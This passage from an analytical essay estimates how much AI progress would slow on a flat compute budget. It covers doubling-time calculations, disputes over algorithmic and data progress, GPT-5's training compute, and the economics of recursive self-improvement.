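On a flat budget, the growth of compute falls from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year. The rule lengthens the doubling time by the ratio of the logarithms:

ln 5 ÷ ln 1.49 = 1.61 ÷ 0.40 = 4.0

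If the time horizon now doubles every four months, roughly in line with 2026 estimates, it would double every 16 months on a flat budget. Increasing it from one working day to a month of 20 working days requires 4.3 doublings. That would take 17 months at the faster pace and almost six years at the slower one.

The 16-month figure depends on all of these assumptions:

- All of a laboratory's research compute has grown fivefold a year, not just its largest training run.
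- This growth produced the four-month doubling time.
- Chips keep improving 49% a year after spending stops rising.
- The laboratory keeps the same split between training and experiments.
- Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so neither human researchers nor AI systems can make up for a lack of it.
- *γ* stays constant at levels of compute that nobody has tested.
- Algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth.
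- Training data keeps up, and models don't start using more compute per task.

The second assumption is doubtful. With the published values of *γ* and *λ*/*β*, fivefold growth in compute produces a doubling time of 5.8 months, so something else has probably contributed to the recent pace. If 5.8 months is the starting point, the doubling time under a flat budget would be almost two years.

Progress would also slow over several years instead of all at once. If *λ* is 1, the gap between the actual and the long-run rate of algorithmic progress halves about every 21 months on a flat budget, compared with about every five months while compute grows fivefold a year.

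The table changes one assumption at a time. The staff rows use a variant in which human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress and are given two-thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 60% a year.

| Change to the calculation | Doubling time on a flat budget, months |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Chips improve 30% a year instead of 49% | 25 |
| Research compute had grown fourfold a year, not fivefold | 14 |
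| The time horizon had doubled every seven months, not four | 28 |
| Staff matter and keep growing 60% a year | 12 |
| Staff matter and stop growing | 18 |

### Faster progress with slower compute growth

Recent progress seems to contradict the rule. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If research compute had slowed as much, progress should have slowed by about half (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 6 = 0.51). Yet the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

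Chip sales are a poor measure of research compute, because laboratories use chips bought over several years and can take a larger share of them. But a larger share doesn't explain the acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. With chips improving 49% a year, the 2025 spending buys about 2.7 times as much computing as the 2024 spending did, while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's total computing power grew faster than its research compute, but much of the increase was used to serve customers.

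Reasoning training explains more. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which includes reasoning training. Then researchers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At that rate, raising post-training compute a hundredfold, to match pre-training, helps as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute but only roughly doubles the total.

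For a rough estimate of how much this could add, suppose that index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and that a fivefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency each year had produced 6 points a year. An extra hundredfold gain spread over two years would raise that to about 11 points a year, most of the way to 14. Developers can't repeat this gain, because once post-training costs as much as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total cost of training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the rapid growth of post-training could not last much more than a year.

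Inference compute accounts for some of the rest. Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and their scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time the chain grows by the same factor. Longer chains improve results without a larger training run, but the developer pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model. On a flat budget, a laboratory could use ten times as much compute per task only by serving fewer customers or waiting almost six years for cheaper chips.

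The acceleration therefore shows that capabilities can improve faster than compute grows for at least two years when researchers find a neglected use for compute. It is weaker evidence about progress over a decade on a flat budget, because the easy gains from reasoning training came from an unusually low starting point.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models from 2025 show the same shift. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

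In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match GPT-4.5's performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training but only $20 million on pre-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon.

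GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from its compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extrapolates it to a tenfold increase in pre-training over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 matched or beat that trend. It still disappointed many users, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how its reception added to doubts about scaling. Larger training runs still worked, but post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model.

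GPT-5 is evidence against using the largest training run as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence against the rule proposed by Whitfill and colleagues, which counts all research compute, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose even though its final training run got smaller. A laboratory on a flat budget could make similar discoveries, but it would have fewer chips to use in looking for them. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

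### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

How much AI progress would slow depends mostly on what happens to algorithmic progress when compute grows more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms have improved, based on fitting a scaling law with an added time trend to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

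Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues used a separate method to divide the performance gains between inputs, and attributed 60% to 95% to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They also warned that they had not directly observed an efficiency gain as large as 22,000-fold in their data, and that some methods might help only large models.

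Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews later estimates and puts the yearly gain at tenfold, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The range is wide because researchers rarely know how much compute a model used, and methods and compute improved together. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, even estimates that seem to agree may measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

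In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual algorithmic improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Even after they added published estimates for methods they had not tested, the total factor stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

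They found that much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves faster with compute than an LSTM. In their experiments, its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used by notable models in 2023, they estimated that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data accounted for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

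A developer can therefore appear to make algorithmic progress by using more compute. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer each year with unchanged methods. The models' efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when each is compared with an LSTM of the same size, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it doesn't rise at all when they are compared with an older transformer. If spending stopped growing, much of the gain over LSTMs would slow too.

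Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to also slow the discovery of new methods, because an important method may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Their own evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They ran no experiments on training data or post-training.

Better data may account for a large part of the measured progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that apparent improvements in algorithms are often improvements in training text, though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reached a similar result by comparing model designs and datasets from GPT-2's time with newer ones. A dataset like GPT-2's held about 9 billion tokens from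 web pages linked on Reddit. Newer datasets draw on the whole web, with trained classifiers selecting the most useful pages.

Gains from better filtering may not depend much on larger training runs, but gains from distillation do, because a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the teacher first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, so it helps developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier.

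The next table shows how much this dispute matters. It starts from a four-month doubling time and compares the growth of effective compute before and after the budget stops rising.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time on a flat budget, months |
|---|---|
| Improves tenfold a year, whatever happens to compute | 6 |
| Improves threefold a year, whatever happens to compute | 7 |
| Improves threefold a year, with 88% of the gain tied to compute growth | 14 |
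| Slows in proportion to compute growth | 16 |

The slower estimates are more plausible over a long period, because laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments, which they would be unlikely to do if they could find better methods without it. But Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do, so a doubling time of 7 months remains possible for the first few years.

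### A project with a tenth of the compute

In simulations from an informal July 2026 analysis, a project that suddenly lost 90% of its research compute progressed a median of about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because the smaller project takes longer to reach each level of ability and finds better methods along the way. In the long run, the slowdown is

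*N* = 10^(*β*/(1 + *β*)) × *r*^(1/(1 + *β*))

where *r* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *r* is 4 and *β* is 1, *N* is √(10 × 4), or 6.3. If ideas get harder very quickly, better methods can't make up for missing chips and *N* approaches 10. If they hardly get harder, *N* approaches *r*.

After 1.9 years, a laboratory on a flat budget would have a tenth of the compute of one on the fivefold trend. The simulations hold compute constant in both projects after the cut, so this laboratory would not necessarily progress six times more slowly than the one on the trend. They do suggest that a lack of compute still slows progress when researchers can partly replace it with better methods.

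### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could weaken the link between compute and progress by doing AI research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and say their rule holds only until such a feedback loop takes over.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can speed up their own progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires that

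return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1

Each factor is the percentage change in one quantity from a 1% change in another. If the factors were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be 0.86, so each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that the product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. If the index rises 14 points a year, research would become 3.3 times as productive after one year at 9% per point, and 7.1 times at 15%.

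The feedback loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Below that threshold, feedback amplifies growth in other inputs but doesn't replace it. If all the responses stayed constant, a strength of 0.6 would make long-run algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). Halving the growth of every outside input would still halve the rate of progress. In that case, the proportional rule could hold even with a good deal of automation. But the researchers think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

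Bottlenecks could also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training has two parts that each need one unit of compute, and AI systems make one part 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Training then needs 1.01 units instead of 2, so overall efficiency only about doubles. AI systems might likewise become very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at other work.

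Researchers disagree about how strong these limits are. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) includes two authors' view that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data limits would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding more AI agents to a problem also adds repetition and wasted work.

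Some methods work only at scale, which also supports the skeptics. Epoch AI notes that most models of AI-driven research leave out training compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so they may exaggerate what research effort alone can achieve. The article's author thinks limited compute will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but sees about a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

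One of the most dramatic forecasts relies partly on investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, but higher output also pays for more research, so the simulation does not show progress on a flat budget.

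*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, AI can improve quickly without self-sustaining feedback, and the feedback can become self-sustaining before anyone sees an acceleration, so fast progress alone can't settle the question. Data from inside the laboratories would be better evidence. METR welcomed the data on AI's contribution to research in the model cards for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Cunningham and his colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research, which is needed to measure how far AI systems can replace experiments.

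### Asking researchers about slower inputs

Forecasters can also compare these calculations with expert judgment. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has asked them how much less progress they would expect if hardware, data or funding had grown half as much.

When compute grows fivefold a year, cheaper chips account for about 25% of the growth and higher spending for 75%. Under the proportional rule, halving the growth of price-performance on a logarithmic scale would therefore reduce progress by about 12%, and halving the growth of spending would reduce it by about 38%. The rule has no term for data, so it gives no estimate of how progress would change without more data.

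Survey designers have to define "half as much" carefully. If computing became ten times cheaper over some period, "half as much" could mean five times cheaper, which removes 30% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or 3.2 times cheaper, which removes 50%. Respondents also have to imagine one input slowing while the others continue as before, even though chip makers depend on their customers' spending to pay for developing better chips.
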